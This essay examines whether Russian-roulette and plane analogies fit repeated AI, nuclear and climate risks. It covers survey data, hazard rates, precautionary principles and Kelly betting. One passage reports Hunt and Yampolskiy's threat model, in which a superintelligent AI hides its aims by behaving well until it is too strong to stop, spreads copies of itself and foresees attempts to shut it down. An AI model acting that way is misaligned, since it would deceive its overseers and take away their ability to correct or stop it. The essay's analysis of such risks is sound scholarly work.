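# When Single-Gamble Analogies Mislead About Diffuse, Repeated and Partly Controllable Risks

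## What do single-gamble analogies claim, and what do they take for granted?

A single-gamble analogy compares a large, continuing risk to one gamble with fixed odds that a person can accept or refuse. The usual examples are a round of Russian roulette, in which a player loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger, and a flight on an aircraft with a considerable chance of crashing. The argument is that no sensible person would accept those odds, that some technology exposes everybody to similar odds, and that nobody should therefore go ahead with it. People have argued this way about genetically modified crops, nuclear weapons and the climate, and in the past few years mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

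The comparison is persuasive because it involves ruin, an irrecoverable loss that leaves no later choices. Dangerous technologies may well threaten ruin, but seldom in the way a revolver does. The danger lasts for years, many people and firms add to it, the odds change with what they do, and they learn some of what they need to know along the way. Whether these differences change the conclusion depends on how the argument gets from the odds to refusing the gamble, a step that people who use the analogy rarely explain.

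### Roulette and the plane

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the roulette comparison since at least April 2024, when Russell told a media roundtable that it was unacceptable for private companies to play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", according to *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. By February 2026 Russell was criticizing governments, saying that letting companies play this game with every person on earth is a dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026). Neither remark gives odds. At the roundtable, Russell proposed that standards require mathematical proof that an AI system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, rather than calling for plain abstention.

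Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy went further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They compared even a relatively careful attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a revolver "with a live round in almost every chamber". They also did more than most to argue for the comparison. In their view, controlling such a system is impossible even in principle, because people cannot explain, predict or verify the choices of something much cleverer than they are. They argued that nobody could shut it down, since it would exist in many copies and would have foreseen the attempt, and that it might behave well until it was too strong to stop. They ended by calling for a pause while humanity thinks, which is slightly at odds with their argument, because the pause would have to be permanent if control is impossible in principle.

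The plane analogy comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the effects of technology on society. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. He asked whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) soon opened with the same analogy and credited the figure to a survey of over 700 researchers. It recommended buying time and moving at whatever speed lets people get it right. That is sensible, but it doesn't answer the question about the plane, where the only choices are to board or stay behind.

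### Where the 10 percent comes from

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, answered at least part of the survey. Many questions went only to random subsets. AI Impacts asked one subset for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median among the 162 people who answered was 10 percent. Another 149 people answered a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same outcome by any route, and their median was 5 percent. The broader event includes the narrower one, so it cannot be less probable. AI Impacts suggested that the reversal came from noise between the two groups,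 or from a common tendency to judge a specific scenario more likely than a general one.

So the "over 700" answered the survey, but far fewer answered the question on which the plane analogy is based. This matters less than it might seem because AI Impacts assigns questions at random, as its *FAQ* on its methods explains, so a small number of answers doesn't indicate that people skipped the question. The survey also asked a more general question about the long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at every task. In response, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, and a quarter gave it zero.

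*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger survey round from October 2023, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The medians were again 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

| What researchers gave a probability for in 2023 | Answers | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
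| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of machines better than humans at every task | 2,704 | 38% |

The value of such numbers is disputed. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored an invitation to take part, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people keen to have their voices heard are more likely to respond. AI Impacts answers that respondents who had barely thought about the matter gave the same median, 5 percent. This reasonably answers the charge that worried researchers inflated the result, but it hardly makes the guesses better informed. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues in which forecasters with strong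 track records gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists higher estimates from well-known individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, at 10 to 20 percent, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, at over 10 percent within the next decade.

Even if every respondent were a perfect forecaster, the analogy would have a more basic problem, because it compares two different risks. A passenger wants to know the chance that this flight crashes. The researchers gave a probability for all future AI advances, in most versions with no end date, and presumably allowed for whatever precautions they expect people to take. That is closer to a forecast for the whole history of aviation, including safety engineering, than to the odds for one flight. It also doesn't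 measure how much lower the risk would be if humanity stopped advancing AI.

A comparison based on an Australian survey shifts between units in the same way. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die a year. Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 percent. Noetel, who worked on the survey, calls this at least 4,000 times riskier and likens it to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Five daily crashes with some 300 people aboard each plane would kill about 550,000 people a year, nearly 4,000 times 150, so the multiple seems to compare average deaths per year. That average does not distinguish steady daily crashes from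 a small yearly chance of everyone dying.

In the same survey, half the respondents would refuse a single gamble that solved climate change and added 20 years to human life if it carried even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. But 80 percent would support a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The revolver and plane analogies don't include this choice between two dates with different odds.

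### Four terms for sorting out the odds

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that if releasing an AI model carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

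The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) sets the rate for ordinary human mortality at 1/40, or 0.025 a year, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). Ten years at 0.025 give H = 0.25 and a probability of about 22 percent, which is below 25 percent because each year's rate applies only to people still alive. Similarly, a 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade means a rate of about 0.0105 a year, but almost all of that risk could instead fall in a single month.

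The last distinction is between choosing an act and choosing a policy, which is a plan for what to do at each later point given what people have learned by then. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a faulty one causes a catastrophe one time in five. Success is worth 10 and catastrophe is worth −100. Switching the machine on now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If people first run a harmless, reliable test and switch the machine on only if it is sound, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Someone can therefore reject switching the machine on now and accept the policy of testing it first without contradiction.

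### A real case close to a single throw

In 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, was preparing its first test explosion, code-named Trinity. Some worry remained that the blast might start a chain reaction in the air, ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts the episode as a precedent for AI. Most of the physicists thought ignition improbable, but because so much was at stake, three of them took a closer look. The fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei heated the air faster than air that hot lost energy as radiation, and the physicists judged this very unlikely. The test went ahead in July without igniting the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have done so.

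They end their written report less reassuringly, conceding that the argument was complex, that it lacked satisfactory experimental foundations and that further work was "highly desirable". Häggström takes this as a doubt that the project overrode. But the report is dated 1946, so it is better evidence of what they still thought after the test than of what anyone had written down before it.

The Trinity test had one organisation in charge, one first explosion and a worst case of total loss. It was still not much like Russian roulette, because the behaviour of hot nitrogen was a fixed fact of nature, while where the bullet stops is a matter of chance. The probability of disaster at Trinity measured only the physicists' ignorance, so three people could lower that probability by calculation before the test. The people in charge then accepted a chance of ruin that they thought small enough, but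 the form of a one-shot gamble doesn't determine how small that chance has to be.

### From odds to refusal

To get from "one in ten" to "don't play", an arguer needs seven things to hold.

1. There is one chooser, whose refusal settles the matter. Harris and Raskin deny this in the same talk that contains the plane: no single player, they say, can stop the race. (The complaint that AI companies never asked the people they endanger is a separate one, about consent.)
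2. There is one throw. Once the trigger clicks on an empty chamber the danger is over, so the odds of that throw are the whole of the risk.
3. The chooser knows the odds, and they stay fixed. Nobody can take the bullet out between the decision and the shot. Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible in principle would, if correct, hold the odds near certain disaster.
4. Refusing is safe. "There's no hurry", Hunt and Yampolskiy write; Bostrom, who likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, disagrees.
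5. Nobody learns anything on the way that bears on whether to continue.
6. Nobody can stop midway. This is what the argument about pulling the plug is for.
7. The loss is total and permanent. The wording of the extinction questions, with its "permanent and severe disempowerment", builds this in.

Dropping these assumptions can make the risk look larger or smaller. Many throws may be more dangerous than the single throw in the analogy, and unknown odds may turn out worse than one in ten, but a chance to stop midway makes playing less dangerous. So the differences between a revolver and AI or the climate don't by themselves show that the risk is worth taking.

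When all seven do hold, the choice comes down to a short calculation. If refusing has a value of 1, ruin a value of 0 and winning a value of 1 + g, then playing with a probability p of ruin is worth (1 − p)(1 + g). That is less than 1 whenever g is smaller than p/(1 − p), which is 0.2 for roulette and about 0.11 for the plane. A flight that improved the rest of a passenger's life by 5 percent would be worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the passenger should not board. In Häggström's more lopsided example, a taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. For someone with 40 years to live, the time saved would have to be more than 40,000 times as large to justify the risk.

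The argument depends largely on the size of the prize. If winning doubled the value of what the chooser already has, pulling the trigger even at Russian roulette odds would have an expected value of 5/6 × 2, or about 1.67 times the value of declining. Anyone who would still refuse needs a reason other than expected value.

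## Does repeating a small risk make ruin certain, and does a chance of ruin settle the choice?

Someone may turn down a gamble with a good average payoff because they expect more gambles to follow. Suppose that every exposure to a danger carries the same probability p of ruin, and that the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the odds of another. The chance of surviving n exposures is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, over a century and more than 99.99 percent over a thousand years. For any fixed p above zero, the chance of ruin approaches 1 as n grows, though it takes longer when p is smaller.

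In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a theory of precaution on this arithmetic. They object to judging risks one at a time. If it is reasonable to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk as a "one-off", it is just as reasonable to accept it the next time, and anyone who keeps accepting it will "eventually go bust with probability 1". At one in ten thousand, 10,000 exposures bring the chance of ruin to 63 percent and about 46,000 bring it to 99 percent. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

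Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. It doesn't cover crossing the road, where a mistake kills one person and doesn't spread to anybody else. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident stays local, but they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and which nobody can recall afterwards. They say that urging people to accept the crops because of the risk of famine is like urging them to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also see no need to defer to biologists, arguing that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. But everybody knows how many pockets a roulette wheel has, whereas people dispute the size of p for a new crop, including whether it is above zero,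 and settling that takes biology.

The argument rules out accepting every risk below some fixed threshold no matter how many come along, but it doesn't rule out accepting a few. A hundred exposures at one in ten thousand add up to a risk of just under 1 percent. The fact that 46,000 exposures would almost certainly be fatal is no objection to someone who plans to stop at a hundred.

The total risk also depends on whether the exposures are independent. If the physicists before the Trinity test had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in ten thousand, the risk from ten thousand identical tests would still have been one in ten thousand, not the 63 percent that independent risks would give. Their doubt concerned one fact about hot nitrogen, which the first explosion would have settled. Similarly, if there is a 90 percent chance that modified crops cannot cause ruin at all, the long-run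 probability of ruin from them never rises above 10 percent. Taleb and colleagues could fairly answer that every new organism is different, which makes some of the risks independent, though probably not all.

### When survival forever is possible

Ruin is certain only if the yearly risk also doesn't shrink too quickly. Let h₁ be the chance of ruin in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second year given survival of the first, and so on. The chance of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. If ruin isn't certain in any single year, this product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. The cumulative hazard H gives the same answer, because the survival probability e^(−H) falls to zero only if H grows without limit.

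If the yearly hazard rate starts at 1 percent and falls by 5 percent each year, to 0.95 percent, then 0.9025 percent, and so on, the rates add up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The risk for all time is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent, so humanity has about an 82 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe, even though the hazard never reaches zero. If the rate is instead 1 percent divided by the number of the year (1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.33 percent, and so on), it also shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the rates grows without limit, roughly as 0.01 times the logarithm of the number of years, so ruin is eventually certain.

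| Hazard rate | Ruin within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% at first, falling by 5% a year | 8% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 3% | 5% | 7% | 100% |

Anyone who chose by the last column alone would choose badly. The hazards that make ruin certain are the safest of the three for about 270 million years, and they take nearly 10^30 years to bring the chance of ruin to one half. Ruin is certain only over infinite time, so for a choice that affects the next few centuries, the total risk over those centuries matters more.

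Hazards can also fall for a while and then level off above zero. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) presents a theoretical model in which the yearly probability of war falls over time. If it falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting point. The eventual probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if the proportional reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, because the yearly probability then never approaches zero. Suppose the first cut takes 5 percent off a 1 percent hazard and each later percentage cut is a tenth smaller than the one before. The hazard never falls below about 0.6 percent a year, which means a 45 percent risk in each later century.

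Philosophers dispute whether the hazards humanity faces will fade. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance that the next hundred years will bring an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. He thinks this is an unusually dangerous period, which began with nuclear weapons and which humanity can end. Other philosophers call it the "time of perils", after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

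David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that high risk doesn't by itself make preventing a catastrophe astronomically valuable. Suppose the risk is r in every century, forever, and each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is five centuries' worth if r is one in six. Removing this century's risk completely, while leaving all later risks alone, would raise that to six. The gain is one century's worth whatever r is. For prevention to be astronomically valuable, the risk has to fall steeply, fairly soon, and stay very low, which Thorstad regards as a questionable empirical assumption. Even if the risk fell to 0.1 percent a century and stayed there, the expected future would be about a thousand centuries long, and ruin would still be certain eventually.

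### The tightrope, the many-chambered gun and the urn

Some well-known analogies already include repetition. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, compared the nuclear standoff to walking a tightrope. He said we could reasonably expect the walker to stay up for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years. Two hundred years contain about 10.5 million ten-minute periods, so even with a one-in-a-million chance of falling in each, the walker would have only about 3 chances in 100,000 of staying up. Unlike in Russian roulette, the danger continues without anybody deciding to take another turn. The analogy leaves out the possibility that the walker gets steadier with practice, and it doesn't show how the walker could get down safely.

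The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman has used the roulette comparison most persistently, in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985) and later writings. His model has two states, armed defence and global war. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and returned to armed defence both times. He argued that with nuclear weapons people have to assume there is no way back, which makes global war an "absorbing" state in the terms of probability theory. In his model, a third world war is mathematically certain on the present path, as long as every year carries some chance of one.

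In *Nuclear War*, Hellman counts every small war, every threat of force and every day on which a computer can fail as another pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with a different number of chambers each time. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, which corresponds to a gun with two or three chambers. Each of the 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980 presumably corresponds to a gun with a great many chambers. A player who uses a 600-chambered revolver once a day has a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month.

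The same essay begins with a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss and is therefore bound to win a dollar eventually. Hellman points out that this guarantee needs unlimited funds. His own guarantee of war has a similar weakness, because it needs unlimited time at odds that don't fade. In 1985 he wrote that it makes no difference whether the probability varies with time, but the sums above show this is wrong. He comes closer in *On the Probability of Nuclear War* when he says that the only way to survive is to keep driving the probability towards zero, though the table's last row shows that even this may not be enough.

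Hellman's remedy describes the problem better than his proof does. He adds a third state to the model, a permanent peace that, like global war, is absorbing. If each year brings a chance p of global war and a chance q of reaching permanent peace, the probability that war comes first is p/(p + q). With p at 1 percent and q at 4 percent, that is 20 percent. The overall risk can therefore stay limited even if the yearly danger doesn't fall before peace is reached, provided that permanent peace is possible and likely enough to come in time.

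In later work Hellman relies much less on infinity. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* estimates that nuclear deterrence fails with a probability on the order of 1 percent a year, which would give a child born today worse than even odds of living out a natural life without a nuclear war. Hellman knows that the rate isn't constant, since the worst month of 1962 probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years, but he uses a constant rate because nobody can foresee when the next such month will come. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2021, he was willing to extend a yearly estimate over several decades but not over a million years. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk to Russian roulette and judged that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and was now pulling it once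 a year. With a six-chambered gun, that is a rise from about 1.2 percent a year to nearly 17 percent. These numbers are rough, but decades of risk at 1 percent a year are alarming enough without the claim that war is inevitable.

In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye objects to coin-flip arguments because flips are independent, whereas human affairs are more like loaded dice. He writes that war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. This is a good reason to doubt fixed odds, but it doesn't defeat the theorem, which doesn't depend on independence. If the yearly hazard, given everything that has happened so far, never drops below some level above zero, ruin is still certain. Nye makes a stronger case with a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 percent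 this year and people cut it every year to 80 percent of the previous year's level, the total for all time is 5 percent. If they halved it every year instead, the total would be only 2 percent, even though the yearly risk would never reach zero, which is what advocates of abolition complain about in Nye's account.

The nuclear roulette analogy also leaves out what happens when one country disarms alone. Nye worries that this would embolden aggressors, and Hellman concedes that even abolishing all existing weapons wouldn't remove the danger, since people would still know how to build new ones.

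*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back, because knowledge is permanent. The risk comes with each draw rather than each year, so a civilisation that stopped inventing would stop adding to it. The odds are unknown because nobody can say how many black balls there are, and if there are none, no number of draws leads to ruin. The analogy leaves out the influence of the person drawing. Researchers choose which fields to explore and in what order, and an earlier invention, such as a vaccine, can make a later one harmless. Bostrom allows for some of this with the words "by default", because he thinks much stronger policing and global governance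 could let a civilisation survive a black ball.

### Is the cost of ruin infinite?

Taleb and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite, and any chance of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm. Gains, they say, are necessarily finite and can never offset it. If they are right, one exposure is enough to settle the choice, however small the chance of ruin and however large the possible gain.

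But refusing a risky option is rarely free of risk. Taleb and colleagues mention mass extinctions at intervals of millions of years, so a humanity that took no technological risks would still have some chance of ruin. Every option then has an infinite expected loss. An option with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes out as bad as one with a 99 percent chance, and a programme to deflect asteroids comes out no better than doing nothing. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that nature has survived so many variations that people can treat some risks as practically zero. But those risks are still above zero, and the authors also argue that mere uncertainty about a probability expected to be zero is enough to produce infinities.

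It is also odd to count only losses over all future time. A permanent benefit, such as eradicating a disease, lasts as long as the future does, so the same method gives it infinite value too. Worse, the infinite loss conflicts with the argument about one-offs, because constant small risks cannot both make ruin inevitable and leave an infinite expected future to lose. If every year carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin, humanity can expect about 10,000 more years, so the future that ruin would take away is finite on average. It can be infinite on average only if the annual risk falls over time.

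A defender of precaution can stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and still put avoiding it first. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that rules of this kind are incoherent. Under one such rule, as Stewart (2024) restates it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, an act is better if it is less likely to be fatal, and two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Peterson combined this with the modest requirement that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two energy policies each carry a 1 percent risk of extinction, but one has a 10 percent chance of famine and the other a 50 percent chance. The two policies are equally good under the precautionary rule, but under the modest requirement the one with the lower chance of famine is better.

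Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that people need precaution most where they can't compare the probabilities or the values. Stewart then proved the inconsistency without assuming that all acts are comparable, which largely answers that objection. An easier way to avoid the inconsistency is to reject the part about ties. Stewart acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of precaution may do this, and in the energy example that is obviously the part to reject.

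Another of these results is harder to avoid. In 2019, H. Orri Stefánsson, building partly on Peterson, assumed that some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe can be offset by making a good ordinary outcome more likely and a worse one less likely. As Stefánsson summarises the result in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, a precautionary rule then has one of two defects. It may violate transitivity, so that someone prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Or it may give conflicting advice when applied to single decisions and to all of them together, for instance by allowing each chemical in a set but forbidding the set, even though the chemicals don't interact. The second defect is the same problem that arises from treating repeated risks as one-offs, but here it is an objection to precaution.

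In reply, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021), and later Daniel Steel and Bartha (2023), rejected the assumption that benefits can offset a greater chance of catastrophe. In their "lexical" model, people compare options first by the probability of catastrophe, and ordinary costs and benefits only break ties. The model satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity, which says that a good enough chance of gain can justify some risk of any outcome, however bad. The model also fixes the ranking problem, because a 1 percent risk of extinction is now better than a 2 percent risk.

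Under the lexical model, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion would justify any amount of poverty, and since two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, ordinary benefits would almost never count. Stefánsson also raises a problem with setting the threshold for catastrophe. Suppose a government counts some number of patients in intensive care as catastrophic, and its experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most one fewer than that. A large economic gain can then justify avoiding the lockdown. But if a single unreliable expert predicts one more patient, no economic gain can. Making the threshold vague leads either to circular choices or to situations in which every option is forbidden. This is less of a worry for extinction, since Stefánsson grants that nearly going extinct may differ in kind from going extinct. He also accepts that the lexical model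 may often be more useful in practice than expected utility, when nobody can supply the numbers that expected utility requires.

But suppose someone adopts the model in full and gives avoiding ruin absolute priority. If playing carries a 2 percent chance of ruin and refusing carries 3 percent, this person has to play. The rule requires choosing the option with the least chance of ruin, and whether that option is refusal depends on the facts.

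### The rule against staking everything

Gamblers have their own reason for avoiding ruin, and it needs no infinite costs at the start. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. Suppose that a gambler wins each even-money bet with probability w and stakes a fraction f of current wealth every time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the share of wins settles near w, so the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

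G = w ln(1 + f) + (1 − w) ln(1 − f)

per bet. Setting the derivative to zero gives w/(1 + f) = (1 − w)/(1 − f), and hence f = 2w − 1. At the odds of Russian roulette, w is 5/6 and the gambler should stake two thirds of the total. Wealth then typically grows by about 27 percent a round.

A gambler who wanted to maximise expected money would stake everything each time, because average wealth then grows by 67 percent a round. After ten rounds the average is about 165 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 16 percent chance of having 1,024 times that sum and an 84 percent chance of having nothing. As the rounds continue, the probability that the Kelly gambler is ahead approaches 1.

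In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander argues that a sensible gambler never stakes everything, even on an excellent bet, and that people do stake everything when they pursue a technology that could destroy the world. Alexander still considers technology in general an excellent bet and thinks excessive caution has done great harm, for example with nuclear power. When other technologies fail, the damage is limited, and people recover and try again.

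The comparison is apt in one respect, because it separates the quality of a bet from the size of the stake. However, the mathematics describes how a fortune grows over a long series of bets. It relies on the share of wins stabilizing as the bets accumulate, which cannot happen in a single bet. Valuing wealth by its logarithm could justify the rule for a single bet, but because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, it would again make ruin infinitely bad and leave no way to rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin.

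Kelly's rule also covers how much to stake, but humanity can't stake only two thirds of itself. If the only choices are f = 0 and f = 1, then G is zero for refusing and minus infinity for playing whenever w is below 1. The rule then loses all its useful detail, and the advice is to refuse even at odds of a trillion to one in the player's favour. It still gives a reason to look for smaller stakes, by trying something where a failure stays contained and expanding if it goes well. Taleb and colleagues similarly call for boundaries that keep shocks from spreading, so that people can experiment with only local harm.

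Where nobody can make the stake smaller, repetition still counts against a policy of accepting every favourable bet. Someone who maximises expected value can avoid that policy if there is a limit to how good things can get. Suppose that each round of Russian roulette a player survives doubles the value of what they have, up to ten times its present value. At eight times, one more pull is worth 5/6 × 10, or about 8.3, which is slightly better than stopping. The player therefore plays four rounds before quitting, long after most people would have stopped. At the outset, this plan has an expected value of 4.8 times the present value and a 52 percent chance of death.

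## Should repeated risks be judged one at a time or as a series?

The player who plans to stop after four rounds can accurately describe that plan as four gambles at one in six or as one gamble at 52 percent. Someone who compares expected values will reach the same decision either way. But many rules about dangerous activities forbid any risk above a threshold. Such a rule can forbid a programme as a whole while allowing each of its parts when they are judged separately.

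Suppose a government permits any activity with less than a 1 percent chance of ruin, and a programme has twenty steps, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance. Each step passes when judged alone, but the whole programme carries a risk of 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent, nearly ten times the limit. A government that applied the limit to the cumulative risk would stop after two steps, because two carry a risk of 0.9975 percent and three carry almost 1.5 percent.

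Almost any risk will fall below a threshold if someone divides it into small enough parts. Even the 9.5 percent risk, spread over a year, comes to less than 0.03 percent a day. Someone can also group so many unrelated activities together that the risk of ordinary life exceeds the threshold. So a threshold is of little use until the people applying it decide which risks to count together and over what period.

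The best-known statements of the precautionary principle don't specify whether repeated risks should be judged one at a time or as a series. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two of them. The Rio Declaration of 1992 concerns "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and the Wingspread statement of 1998 applies when "an activity raises threats of harm". Either could be applied to one field trial of a new crop or to the whole practice of planting it.

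Judging by expected value avoids this problem. Suppose each step people survive adds 1 percent of the starting value. The first step is then worth 0.995 × 1.01, or about 1.005 times the starting value, and all twenty together are worth 0.905 × 1.2, or about 1.09 times, so both are worth taking. If each step added only 0.4 percent, the first would be worth 0.999 and the series 0.977, so neither would be worth taking. A theorem from 1963 explains why the judgments of the step and the series match in both cases.

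### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

The economist Paul Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described offering some lunch companions a bet in which they would choose a side of a coin, then win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused, saying that the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but was willing to take a hundred such bets. The series is appealing because it brings in $5,000 on average, and Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing money overall at about 1 in 2,300.

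Samuelson thought that the colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers. A hundred bets make a loss much less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, and someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh that outcome too. He proved that if such a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth within some range, then no finite series of independent bets of that kind is worth accepting if it keeps their wealth within that range.

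The proof works backwards from the last toss. After 99 tosses the colleague will be between $9,900 poorer and $19,800 richer. By assumption the colleague would refuse another toss at any of those levels, so 99 tosses are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. More generally, if each bet lowers expected utility, so that E(U_{t+1} | U_t) < U_t at every stage, then E(U_n) < U_0 for the series. The proof also works with the inequalities reversed. If every step is worth taking at every point the series can reach, the series is worth taking too, so an expected-utility maximiser never approves all twenty steps of a programme individually and then rejects the programme.

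The condition about wealth matters because, as Samuelson warns in a footnote, a long series may be a good choice for someone who would accept single bets once richer, provided that losses don't become infinitely painful on the way down. A person who values money by its logarithm refuses this bet only when they own less than $200 in total, because (W + 200)(W − 100) is greater than W² for any larger wealth W. The colleague presumably had more than that, so poverty is unlikely to explain the refusal.

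Some critics blame the theory instead. The economist Matthew Rabin called its implications here "ludicrous". Stefánsson traces the result to a dominance principle, which says that people who would decline an extra bet whatever the earlier bets yielded should also decline it before they know those results. Stefánsson argues that anyone who thinks it can be rational to dislike risk has good reason to reject this principle. Before the first toss, the hundredth bet is a small part of a package that will almost certainly make money, but once 99 results are in, it is a single coin toss. So someone who cares about the spread of the final total can want the hundredth bet before the first toss but not after the 99th.

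Even so, repeating a gamble does not make it safer when the possible loss is ruin. A hundred coin tosses are attractive because the wins offset the losses, but the gambler must survive to collect. Suppose every toss also carries a 0.5 percent chance of killing the gambler.

| Tosses | Chance of losing money overall, ignoring the risk of death | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 17% | 4.9% |
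| 100 | 0.04% | 39% |

Repeating a favorable bet makes an overall financial loss less likely, but repeating a risk of death makes death more likely. Samuelson notes that even insurers don't reduce their total risk by adding ships. They reduce each owner's risk by dividing the ships among more owners, and he argues that his colleague should likewise have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. The risk of extinction can't be divided in this way, because everyone who takes a share of it still stands to lose everything.

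### Precaution over time

Precautionary principles appeal to people partly because governments delay action. The philosopher Johanna Thoma examines this appeal in *Time for Caution* (2022). Under these principles, people should drop or cut back an activity, or take protective measures, once its possible harms pass some threshold of likelihood and severity. Thoma argues that risks large enough to pass the threshold typically build up over time. One more year of emissions, or one more release of a modified organism, may not be enough to trigger the principle, and the same will be true next year.

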